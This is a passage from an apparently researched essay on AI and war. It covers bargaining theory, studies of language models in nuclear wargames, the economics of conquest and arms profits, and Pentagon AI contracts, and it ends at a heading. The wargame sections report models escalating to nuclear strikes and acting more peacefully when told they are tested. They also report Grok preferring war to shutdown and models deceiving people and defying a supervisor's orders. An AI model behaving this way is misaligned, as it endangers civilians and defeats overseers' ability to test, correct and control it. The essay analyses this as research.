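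The models also treat humanity as a single player. Fearon deliberately leaves out wars that happen because leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice. Suppose one company decides whether to attack an AI, and war would cost humanity 0.2 in total but the company only 0.01. The most the company would concede to the AI drops from 0.6 to 0.41. If it was also a little too optimistic about winning, there might be no deal it would accept, even though humanity as a whole would be much better off with one.

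Some writers think these arguments overstate the chance of war, because rivals usually end up coexisting. Criminal gangs fight over territory for years without wiping each other out. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it's easier to swim somewhere else. On this view, greater intelligence wouldn't make an AI more likely to attack, since it would also make trading with people or avoiding them easier.

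Goldstein accepts that most conflicts don't end in war, and Fearon's model explains why. The animal examples are less reassuring about AI. Wolves and monkeys don't become several times more powerful within a year, so neither has much reason to strike before the other gets stronger. Jellyfish have survived partly because people don't want their habitat. People have wiped out many other species without hostility, by clearing the forests where they lived.

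## What current AI models do in simulated wars

Researchers have put existing language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis and recorded what they did. Many of these experiments are wargames, in which players make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict. In one tournament, models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, but in a much larger test, models chose to use them in fewer than 2% of their answers.

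*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which AI agents controlled eight invented countries. It compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now several generations old. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that all five escalated, even from a neutral start. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

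### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action. It could bluff, because the announcement wasn't binding. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

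The rules gave territory to whichever side chose the more aggressive option, and gave more when the gap between the two choices was bigger. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each level. "Tactical use" means a strike on a military target, and "strategic threat" means a threat to destroy major cities.

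| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of games. But Payne ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike and seems to count everything from the tactical level up as use, so the 95% may include games in which a model only made threats. Models launched all-out attacks three times. Gemini chose to launch one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but a random accident, which the simulation included to represent human and technical errors, raised its choice to the top of the scale.

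Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model picked one. The most conciliatory thing any model did was send its forces back to where they had started, which happened 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

It is hard to say how much stubbornness explains why the models avoided concessions. Territory decided the game, and a model that made a concession while its opponent pressed forward would lose territory. A good player with no preference for war might have avoided concessions too.

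### What a deadline does

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

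In one scenario, two countries compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after turn 15 gets everything. Suppose a country is behind on the last turn, and an ordinary move gives it no chance of winning while a nuclear strike gives it a 50% chance. If only winning counts, the strike is the better move however many people it kills. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly when it was behind on turn 15. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous, noted that it would have no later turn to recover, and made a limited strike that won the game.

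GPT-5.2's opponents had read its earlier restraint as weakness. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before an all-out attack. In Fearon's model, two sides may go to war when they disagree about how they would fare in it. Claude and Gemini misjudged their prospects in this way even though each could see a record of its opponent's recent announcements and actions.

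The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and two of the three all-out attacks happened in that scenario. So Payne's tournament can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, as in Salib and Goldstein's game between an AI and humanity, and a game ended as soon as anyone attacked. When the players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew it would last ten periods, every game did. Players have no reason to hold back in the tenth period, because there is no later cooperation to protect. If both sides expect an attack in the tenth period,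 they also have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

Adding a third player raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81%. In two-player games, letting the players message each other lowered the share to 42.5%, even though they could promise peace and then attack.

### Why a larger test found so little nuclear use

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

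In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

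This looks like the opposite of Payne's result, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from how the results are counted. Payne's 95% is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, and the choices were independent, 47% of games would still include at least one nuclear strike. Payne lists only 28 actions at or above the tactical level, excluding those in a game's final turn. Even if both sides had acted at that level in the final turn of every game, such actions would make up about 11% of all choices. That is still well above Jensen and colleagues' 2%, but much closer to it than 95% is.

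The rules probably explain the rest. Jensen and colleagues' models had no score to raise or opponent to beat, and could recommend restraint without losing anything. Frightening language seems to matter less. When the researchers added statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

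The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked DeepSeek the same question might therefore get different advice on whether to threaten a nuclear strike.

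The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

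Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against cooperating with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may have exaggerated this result. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

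### Playing to win

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, directly changed the objective in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war and even stopped the demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, so the results justify a larger experiment but aren't yet strong evidence.

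Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the instruction to win in a simpler setting. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round contest. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent didn't, so a launch guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected it to win, and there was no mention of civilians or ethics. Several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so Touchent described the decision as a move in an academic game.

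GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when Alpha was going to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of the English runs in which Alpha would otherwise lose, but in none of those in which the sides were level or Alpha was ahead. Comparing GPT-5.2's results here with those in the studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues shows how much one model's behaviour can change with the task.

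| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country against another model | Tactical level or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a final turn that decides the winner | Tactical level or above in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Win a game in which a launch guarantees victory | Launch in 100% of runs |

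The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches as much as its objective does. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to think in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt had not mentioned. However, models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese.

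In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but say much less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. League and Dawson instead suspect the games' objectives. Both explanations could be true. A model told to win may turn to threats because most of its training text about winning a nuclear crisis recommends them.

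People escalate in wargames too. Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). League and Dawson point out that games generally push human players towards action more than real crises do. Payne's study had no human players under the same rules, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so neither study can show that the models were more warlike than people would have been.

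Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, reports less dramatic results from a different design. Keay gave a model material on military doctrine and past crises, explicitly asked it to weigh escalation against restraint, and ran hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including in a 2030 war over Taiwan. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional fighting. It usually stayed limited, and most simulations ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay thinks governments could use such simulations to explore how crises might develop. But asking a model to consider restraint may make it more restrained, much as telling a model to win leads to more nuclear launches.

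*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a documented safety case that outsiders can check. In an open-ended game, a language model may choose the moves and also decide what happens after each one. Its decisions about outcomes could then make a crisis worse, and the escalation would be wrongly attributed to the players' moves.

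### Newer models and the effect of being tested

Developers have since released much more capable models than those in Payne's tournament. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model played a leader who could start a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy. Each prompt listed the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as high or low, which gave 32 combinations. The model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100.

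The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure fell from 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The relative weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. The models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what sort of answer to give, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that they were being deceptive. Whatever the reason, a developer who tells a model that it is in a safety test could get much more peaceful answers than a general who asks it for a plan.

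*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal test of models available in November 2026. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 of 32 when they were French and 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. When it played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it played China, it never struck the United States. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5, and the other developers' models struck most of the time regardless of the victims' nationality. The samples are small, but the difference between 0 and 27 of 32 runs is too large to attribute to chance. Countries' real nuclear policies could explain some of the differences that Jensen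 and colleagues found, but they can't explain these, because the scenarios differed only in who would die.

### What the tests say about a superintelligence

These experiments are better evidence about how a model would advise a government than about what it would want for itself, because the prompts supply most of the motives. One of the two leaders in Payne's experiment was described as ambitious, unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini referred to that description when it explained its moves. Like a person who plays a ruthless emperor in a board game, a model that plays an aggressive leader well may have no wish for war outside the game.

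Unlike the pi machine, the models also had nothing of their own at stake. No strike in Payne's tournament could affect the computers running Claude. Fitoussi reports a case closer to the pi machine's, in which Grok would rather drag people into war than be switched off. If that held up in larger tests, it would be more relevant to the question of an AI's own reasons than simulated missile launches are. But stories about computers that refuse to be switched off are common in the texts models learn from, so Grok could have been imitating them.

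*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. These results are a serious warning for anyone who plans to control a military AI by giving it orders. They are weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own, because a model can disobey one order while pursuing a mission set elsewhere in its prompt.

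The clearest signs of a preference that the prompts didn't supply point towards restraint. GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against other models without a deadline, partly because it kept choosing caution when the rules rewarded aggression. Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened cities but never chose to destroy them. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 always turned down a guaranteed victory when the sides were level. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training in which people rated its answers and marked down harmful ones, though outsiders can't confirm this. These results give some support to Thorstad's view that an AI could find power useful and still have scruples about how it gets it. But the restraint was easily overcome, since GPT-5.2 dropped it when facing a deadline and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more willing to launch when it reasoned in English.

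A superintelligence might not make current models' mistakes. It could be better at telling a bluff from a real threat, and it might give the same answer in every language. It would also be better at noticing when people were testing it. If one added sentence can make today's models look much more peaceful, a misaligned superintelligence could work out which answers its testers hoped to see. Peaceful answers would then be weak evidence that it was safe. A model also doesn't need a hidden goal to obey an order to win, and a more capable model that behaved like GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game would carry out that order more effectively.

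To learn about an AI's own reasons for acting, researchers would need to test it without assigning it a role in a war. They could give a model a long project unrelated to strategy, such as cataloguing beetles, and let it come across news that fighting might soon reach the data centre it runs in. The model might copy its files abroad, warn its owners, carry on as before or try to interfere in the dispute. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with different countries and languages, without letting the model realise that the war was invented.

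## Who has profited from war

In Payne's nuclear tournament, a model won by gaining territory, and ruined cities didn't count against it. Real governments have to pay for their wars and then hold the territory they take. People who say war is profitable may mean that conquest enriches the conquering state, that war makes a whole country richer, or that it makes money for particular companies. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, since a company can make a fortune from a war that ruins the government it sells to.

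### When conquest pays the conqueror

Before the First World War, many Europeans assumed that a country grew richer by taking its neighbours' land. The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that this was no longer true of industrial countries, because their wealth depended on credit, contracts and foreign trade. Confiscating that wealth would cause bank failures and unpaid debts, and the damage would spread to the conqueror's own banks. A conqueror could avoid this by respecting property, but its citizens would then gain almost nothing, because the same people would still own everything.

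Angell's book appeared under the title *The Great Illusion* in 1910. After war broke out in 1914, Angell gained an undeserved reputation for having said that war was impossible. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, defended a weaker claim than Angell's, that a war of conquest could bring some economic gain but the expected gain was worth considerably less than the war would cost.

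Angell underrated taxation. A conqueror can leave factories with their owners and take a share of the output each year. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied German, French, Japanese and Soviet occupations and concluded that ruthless conquerors could profit from modern economies.

Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year, and its people need 40 of that to live and keep working. A conqueror invades, and resistance and broken trade links reduce production to 70. The conqueror can then take 30 a year. If troops and police cost 10 a year, it gains 20 a year and takes five years to recover the 100 it spent on the war. If production falls to 50 instead, the conqueror gains nothing. A poorer country with the same needs that produced only 50 before the invasion would produce 35 after a 30% fall, which is too little to support its own people. Modern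 economies are therefore more tempting targets in one respect, because they produce much more than their people need to survive.

Industrial societies can be easier for an occupier to control. City dwellers depend on wages and rations, and the occupier can work through the existing tax offices, banks and railways. After defeating France in 1940, Germany charged it 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the cost of the occupation. The French government raised the money, and Germany used it to buy French goods, so it didn't need to run every French factory itself.

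Extracting wealth from occupied territory depends on getting enough people to cooperate. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect coal, miners and officials refused to work for them and deliveries collapsed. But the German government was supporting the strikers with money it didn't have, and it gave up within the year. An occupation that is profitable at first can also become a burden. The Soviet Union took whole factories from East Germany after 1945, but later sold its allies oil at less than the world price.

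Liberman's cases suggest that an occupation can make money, but they are weaker evidence that starting a war for money is wise. Germany drew income from occupied France and still lost the war. The political scientist Stephen Brooks has argued that conquest is now less profitable among the most advanced economies, because companies spread production across many countries and depend on knowledge that is hard to seize. An army that captured Taiwan's chip factories intact would still need foreign suppliers and Taiwanese engineers to run them.

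Governments have still fought wars for economic gain. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) classifies the causes of wars between states since 1870, usually listing several for each. Nationalism was a cause of 57 wars, and long-term economic aims, such as control of resources or trade routes, were a cause of 35. Leaders may overestimate what conquest will bring, or they may expect to keep the gains while others bear the losses.

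### What war does to a country's wealth

*The Price of War* mainly measures what happens to economies after a war begins. Federle and colleagues combined economic data from 60 countries between 1870 and 2023 with records of wars across the world. They located 1,737 battles to work out where the wars between states took place. They then separated countries where fighting happened, which they call war sites, from countries that fought only abroad and countries that took no part.

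They measured a war's intensity by its casualties as a share of the war site's prewar population. For each year after a war began, they estimated how far output, prices and other measures had moved from their earlier trend. The main results are for a war with casualties equal to 2% of the population, about the average in their sample.

In such a war, output at the war site falls by nearly 10% within about four years. It is still about 5% below trend after eight years and takes about twelve to recover fully, although the average war lasts only three. Prices rise to about 20% above trend, and the stock of buildings and machines shrinks by more than 4%. Share prices fall about 20% relative to trend over six years. Output falls more in countries that lose, but it also falls in winning countries that had fighting on their own soil.

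In an earlier policy brief, Federle and colleagues gave a much larger figure, a 30% fall in output after five years. People still quote it, but the 2026 article has replaced it.

A recession might cause a war instead of the other way round. This is a real problem for civil and colonial wars, because growth tends to slow before they begin. Growth shows no such pattern before wars between states, so Federle and colleagues repeated the analysis using only those wars. They also left out six in which short-term economic trouble seemed to play an important part, such as Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The results were nearly the same, and may understate the damage if aggressors tend to attack countries whose economies were about to grow quickly.

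Countries that fight only abroad do much better. On average, their output stays close to trend, while their military spending rises by as much as 2.5% of GDP. Federle and colleagues think this spending probably makes up for the harm to trade. American output grew strongly in both world wars, which may be one reason so many people believe that war is good for an economy.

Economic output includes weapons, so it can rise during a war while people have less of everything else. Suppose a country produces 100 in peacetime and spends 5 on its military, leaving 95 for food, houses and other things people want. If it produces 105 in wartime and spends 20 on its military, output has risen by 5%, but only 85 is left for those things. The weapons may be well worth having if they prevent an invasion, but the rise in output doesn't mean people are richer.

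War can also reduce output in countries that stay out of it. If a country's imports from the war site were worth 3% of its GDP, its output falls by about 2%. Countries that trade little with the war site and don't border it are largely unaffected. A government that sends its army abroad can therefore avoid most of the economic damage, which falls on the people who live where the army fights and on their trading partners.

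### Money from preparing for war

Companies can earn a great deal by selling weapons that governments never use. Evidence that a company's military contracts earn more than they cost is enough to show that it profits from preparation for war, even if no war follows.

The 100 largest arms companies had arms revenues of $766 billion in 2025, according to *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That was 7.7% more than in 2024 after inflation, and revenue rose at 85 of the 100 companies. European companies outside Russia increased their arms revenues by 13%, to $182 billion, mainly because of the war in Ukraine and higher military spending across the region. Arms revenue grew fastest at Anduril and Palantir, which specialise in military AI.

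The United States spends more on its military than any other country, and over half of the Pentagon's budget now goes to private companies. *Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler, 2025) calculated that these companies received $2.4 trillion in contracts from 2020 to 2024. Five of them received $771 billion, more than twice what Congress provided for diplomacy, development and humanitarian aid. In fiscal 2025, unclassified contracts reached a record $521 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026).

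The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that, according to SIPRI, part of the revenue growth at Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms group, may come from higher production costs that it passed on in its prices. Rostec's revenue could therefore rise without the group delivering many more weapons or making much more profit.

A government can buy more weapons and still reduce what arms makers earn, as China has done. It used to pay Chinese arms makers their costs plus 5%, so they earned more when their costs rose. The government introduced new pricing rules in 2019, and the army has since used competitive bidding more. From 2021 to 2025, military revenue fell by 10% after inflation at Norinco, which makes weapons for ground forces, and by 14% at a large rocket and missile maker, according to *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki*, a report in the Polish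 newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An anti-corruption campaign also slowed growth.

Investors can lose money even while a war increases demand for weapons. By late July 2026, about five months after the United States went to war with Iran, Northrop Grumman's shares had fallen by more than 30% and Lockheed Martin's by nearly 13%, according to *Defense tech investors thought the war in Iran could make them millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Yet Northrop had a record order backlog of $105 billion, and American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles that would need replacing.

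The likely explanation is that investors had expected much of this and share prices already reflected it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosted Guided Missile Procurement Before Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's purchases of guided missiles for missile defence rose by 52% in fiscal 2025, before the war. Fore cites an analysis that found a similar pattern in 2022, when several arms companies' shares made much of their gains before Russia invaded Ukraine. A share price falls when investors' expectations worsen, which can happen even if the company is profitable and earning more than it would have in peacetime.

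### Money from the fighting itself

To show that a company profited from a war, researchers have to compare what it earned with what it would have earned in peace. The evidence is clearest when profits changed too much, or too suddenly, for anything but the war to be a likely cause.

*War is a racket* (Butler, 1935) is the most famous accusation of war profiteering. Smedley Butler, a retired major general in the US Marines, defined a racket as something run for the benefit of a few insiders at the expense of almost everyone else, and counted at least 21,000 new American millionaires and billionaires from the First World War. That count is weak evidence by itself, because some of them might have become rich anyway. His figures for the du Pont family's chemical business, which made explosives, are more convincing. According to the Morning Star, a British newspaper, Butler put its average annual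 profit at $6 million from 1910 to 1914 and $58 million from 1914 to 1918. The United States stayed neutral until April 1917, so for most of the second period du Pont was profiting from other countries' war.

The Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in February 2002, and a civil war that had lasted, with interruptions, since 1975 ended within weeks. In *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, Guidolin and La Ferrara (2007) estimated that shares in companies with rights to mine Angolan diamonds returned 4 percentage points less than they normally would have, while similar diamond companies without Angolan mines were unaffected. Investors apparently thought that peace was bad for the companies with Angolan mines.

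This is surprising, since war makes mining dangerous. Guidolin and La Ferrara suggest that the violence kept competitors out, and that a government at war was less able to demand a larger share of the profits. The government may also have handed out mining rights less openly. The result is more convincing because Savimbi died suddenly, so investors had little chance to adjust in advance, whereas they apparently did adjust before the war with Iran. But the study covers a few companies in one country, and it doesn't show that any of them prolonged the war.

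Some people can profit from a war without causing it or taking part in it. *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, a study of how markets react when conflicts begin, found that investors could have made unusually high returns by systematically trading assets at those times.

### Whether arms makers cause wars

Showing that a company caused a war is much harder than showing that it profited from one. The evidence would have to show what the company did, which decision that changed, and why war would have been less likely otherwise, not just that the company had a motive and made a large profit.

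In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a senator from North Dakota, to look for such evidence, because many Americans suspected that arms makers had drawn the country into the First World War. The committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, according to *Merchants of Death*, an official Senate history.

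The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost all the American arms companies the committee investigated had at times paid what amounted to bribes to foreign officials or their friends. None had supported any proposal to limit weapons, and some had worked against almost every one. An agent for American shipbuilders at the 1927 disarmament conference in Geneva claimed credit for its failure. If the conference had succeeded, it would have sharply reduced cruiser orders worth about $54 million.

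Companies also sold weapons by frightening their customers, in a business where, one salesman complained, "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". A Boeing agent who sold ten planes to the government in Canton observed that the sale helped sales to the rival government in Nanking, which now had to catch up. An agent for the British company Vickers, after selling Peru a huge quantity of weapons, boasted to the Peruvians that Chile would buy twice as many, and more modern ones. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of an American shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat whose source had already been discredited.

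Electric Boat, an American submarine maker, came closest to knowingly increasing the risk of war. Its president wrote that the weapons Peru could afford would not ensure victory over a better-armed neighbour and would make conflict more likely. The company sold them anyway. But Peru and Chile settled their dispute peacefully, and a company vice president complained that American diplomats had stopped Peru's orders.

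The committee did not conclude that arms makers alone had started any war. It pointed out that wars rarely have a single cause, but argued that leaving companies free to frighten nations into military action was dangerous. That seems a fair reading of its evidence, which shows that companies made several disputes worse but not that any particular war would have been avoided without them. According to the US Senate's history, the committee found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy. Its investigation ended in 1936, when the Senate cut off its funding after Nye accused the late president Woodrow Wilson of withholding information from Congress before it declared war.

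Federle and colleagues' list of causes also supports this, since none of its eight categories is pressure from arms companies. But they worked mainly from general histories of each war, which might not mention a bribe or a planted newspaper story. To detect secret dealings, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2007) proposed checking arms makers' share prices when fighting suddenly got worse in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. A company that obeys the embargo should gain nothing from the news, so a rise in a company's share price could mean that investors expect it to sell weapons illegally. Even this would show only that the company was supplying a war that had already begun.

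### How a loss to nearly everyone can persist

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger groups whose members each have little at stake. This may help explain why voters put up with war and unnecessary weapons even if these make most people poorer.

Suppose a government plans to spend $1 billion on a weapon that provides only $600 million worth of security. With 100 million taxpayers, each pays $10 for $6 worth of security and loses $4. The company that makes the weapon earns a profit of $100 million, so it could spend tens of millions on lobbying to save the project and still come out ahead. Few taxpayers would spend even an afternoon trying to stop it, because each would save at most $4. The country as a whole is $300 million worse off, but only those who gain have a strong reason to act.

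American arms companies employed 950 lobbyists in 2024, according to Hartung and Semler. They also give tens of millions of dollars to political campaigns and pay for research at think tanks that advise on military policy. When American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the military budget still went up, as the government turned to China. For 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon a record $901 billion, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The 2027 request does not include most of the costs of the war with Iran. The watchdog group POGO found that some of the proposed increases would replace munitions used in that war, while others had less to do with the fighting.

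None of this proves that the extra spending is wasteful. Hartung and Semler think it is, but a government that expects a war with China could reasonably disagree. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave European governments a good reason to buy weapons, regardless of what lobbyists told them.

The burden of a war falls on even more people than the cost of an unnecessary weapon does. Governments borrow to fight, so some of the debt falls to people too young to vote. Much of the damage is done to foreigners, who can't vote in the attacking country. Like the company in the earlier bargaining example, a government that bears little of the burden may choose to fight when a deal would be better for everyone else.

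Olson's argument also has limits when applied to war, because some of the losers are rich and well organised too. Airlines, shipping companies and banks can lose heavily, and Federle and colleagues found that shares generally fall where wars are fought. These businesses can afford to lobby against a war. But each may not know in advance how badly a war would hurt it, whereas a missile maker can see that its missiles will need replacing. Lobbying for a larger budget is also much easier than lobbying for a war. A few committees can approve a larger budget in an ordinary year, while a war usually requires a dispute serious enough for leaders to risk their careers on it.

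### How AI could change the sums

AI could make conquest profitable more often by reducing the cost of force. In the earlier example, the occupier took 30 a year and spent 10 on troops and police. If drones and automated surveillance cut that spending to 2, the occupier would gain 28 a year and recover the cost of the war in under four years instead of five. If AI also halved the cost of the war itself, the occupier would recover it in under two years. Some occupations that now lose money, including those of poorer countries, would become profitable.

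People in the occupied territory could use cheap drones too. If their resistance raised the occupier's costs to 30 a year, the occupier would gain nothing. Cheaper force therefore favours conquest only if it helps the occupier more than the resistance. Watching every street with AI may be easier than building weapons in secret, but the occupier also has many more railways and power lines to protect.

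Sending machines instead of soldiers would also reduce the attacker's casualties. Soldiers' families are among the few people in an attacking country who stand to lose a great deal personally, so they have some of the strongest reasons to organise against a war. Without those deaths, the burden would be mostly taxes and higher prices, spread thinly over millions of people. A war could still be ruinous where it was fought. Iran's drones did lasting damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and such attacks can destroy very valuable equipment while killing few people. Federle and colleagues warn that the link between casualties and a war's severity may change as warfare does, so a war with few deaths could do far more economic damage than past wars with similar death tolls.

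AI could make some kinds of wealth harder to seize. Suppose half of the example country's output of 100 came from AI services. As an army approached, the owners could copy their models abroad and delete the originals, and foreign companies could stop supplying chips. If that half of the economy disappeared and the rest survived, the remaining 50 would leave the occupier with nothing after feeding the population and paying its troops. A thief could also copy a model over a network without invading anyone. If stealing AI is easier than conquering the country that made it, governments have less reason to go to war for it.

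Land, minerals and power stations can't be copied abroad, and they might become more valuable if AI does most of the work and production is limited mainly by energy and materials. Angell assumed that a conqueror needs the conquered to keep trading and producing, and even Germany had to leave French workers enough to live on. An occupier with machines to run the mines and power stations would not need local workers. In the example, it could also try to take the 40 that the inhabitants live on, and would lose little if they refused to work.

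## What military work is worth to AI developers

An occupier that wanted the most capable AI to run its mines and power stations would have to get it from one of a handful of private companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025).

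The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The AI companies agreed to build prototypes that would give the military an advantage or help it make decisions, for uses ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. The Pentagon also hoped to refine their models for cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies had to advise officials on AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the dangers of their own future models. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI.

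### How the contracts compare with revenue

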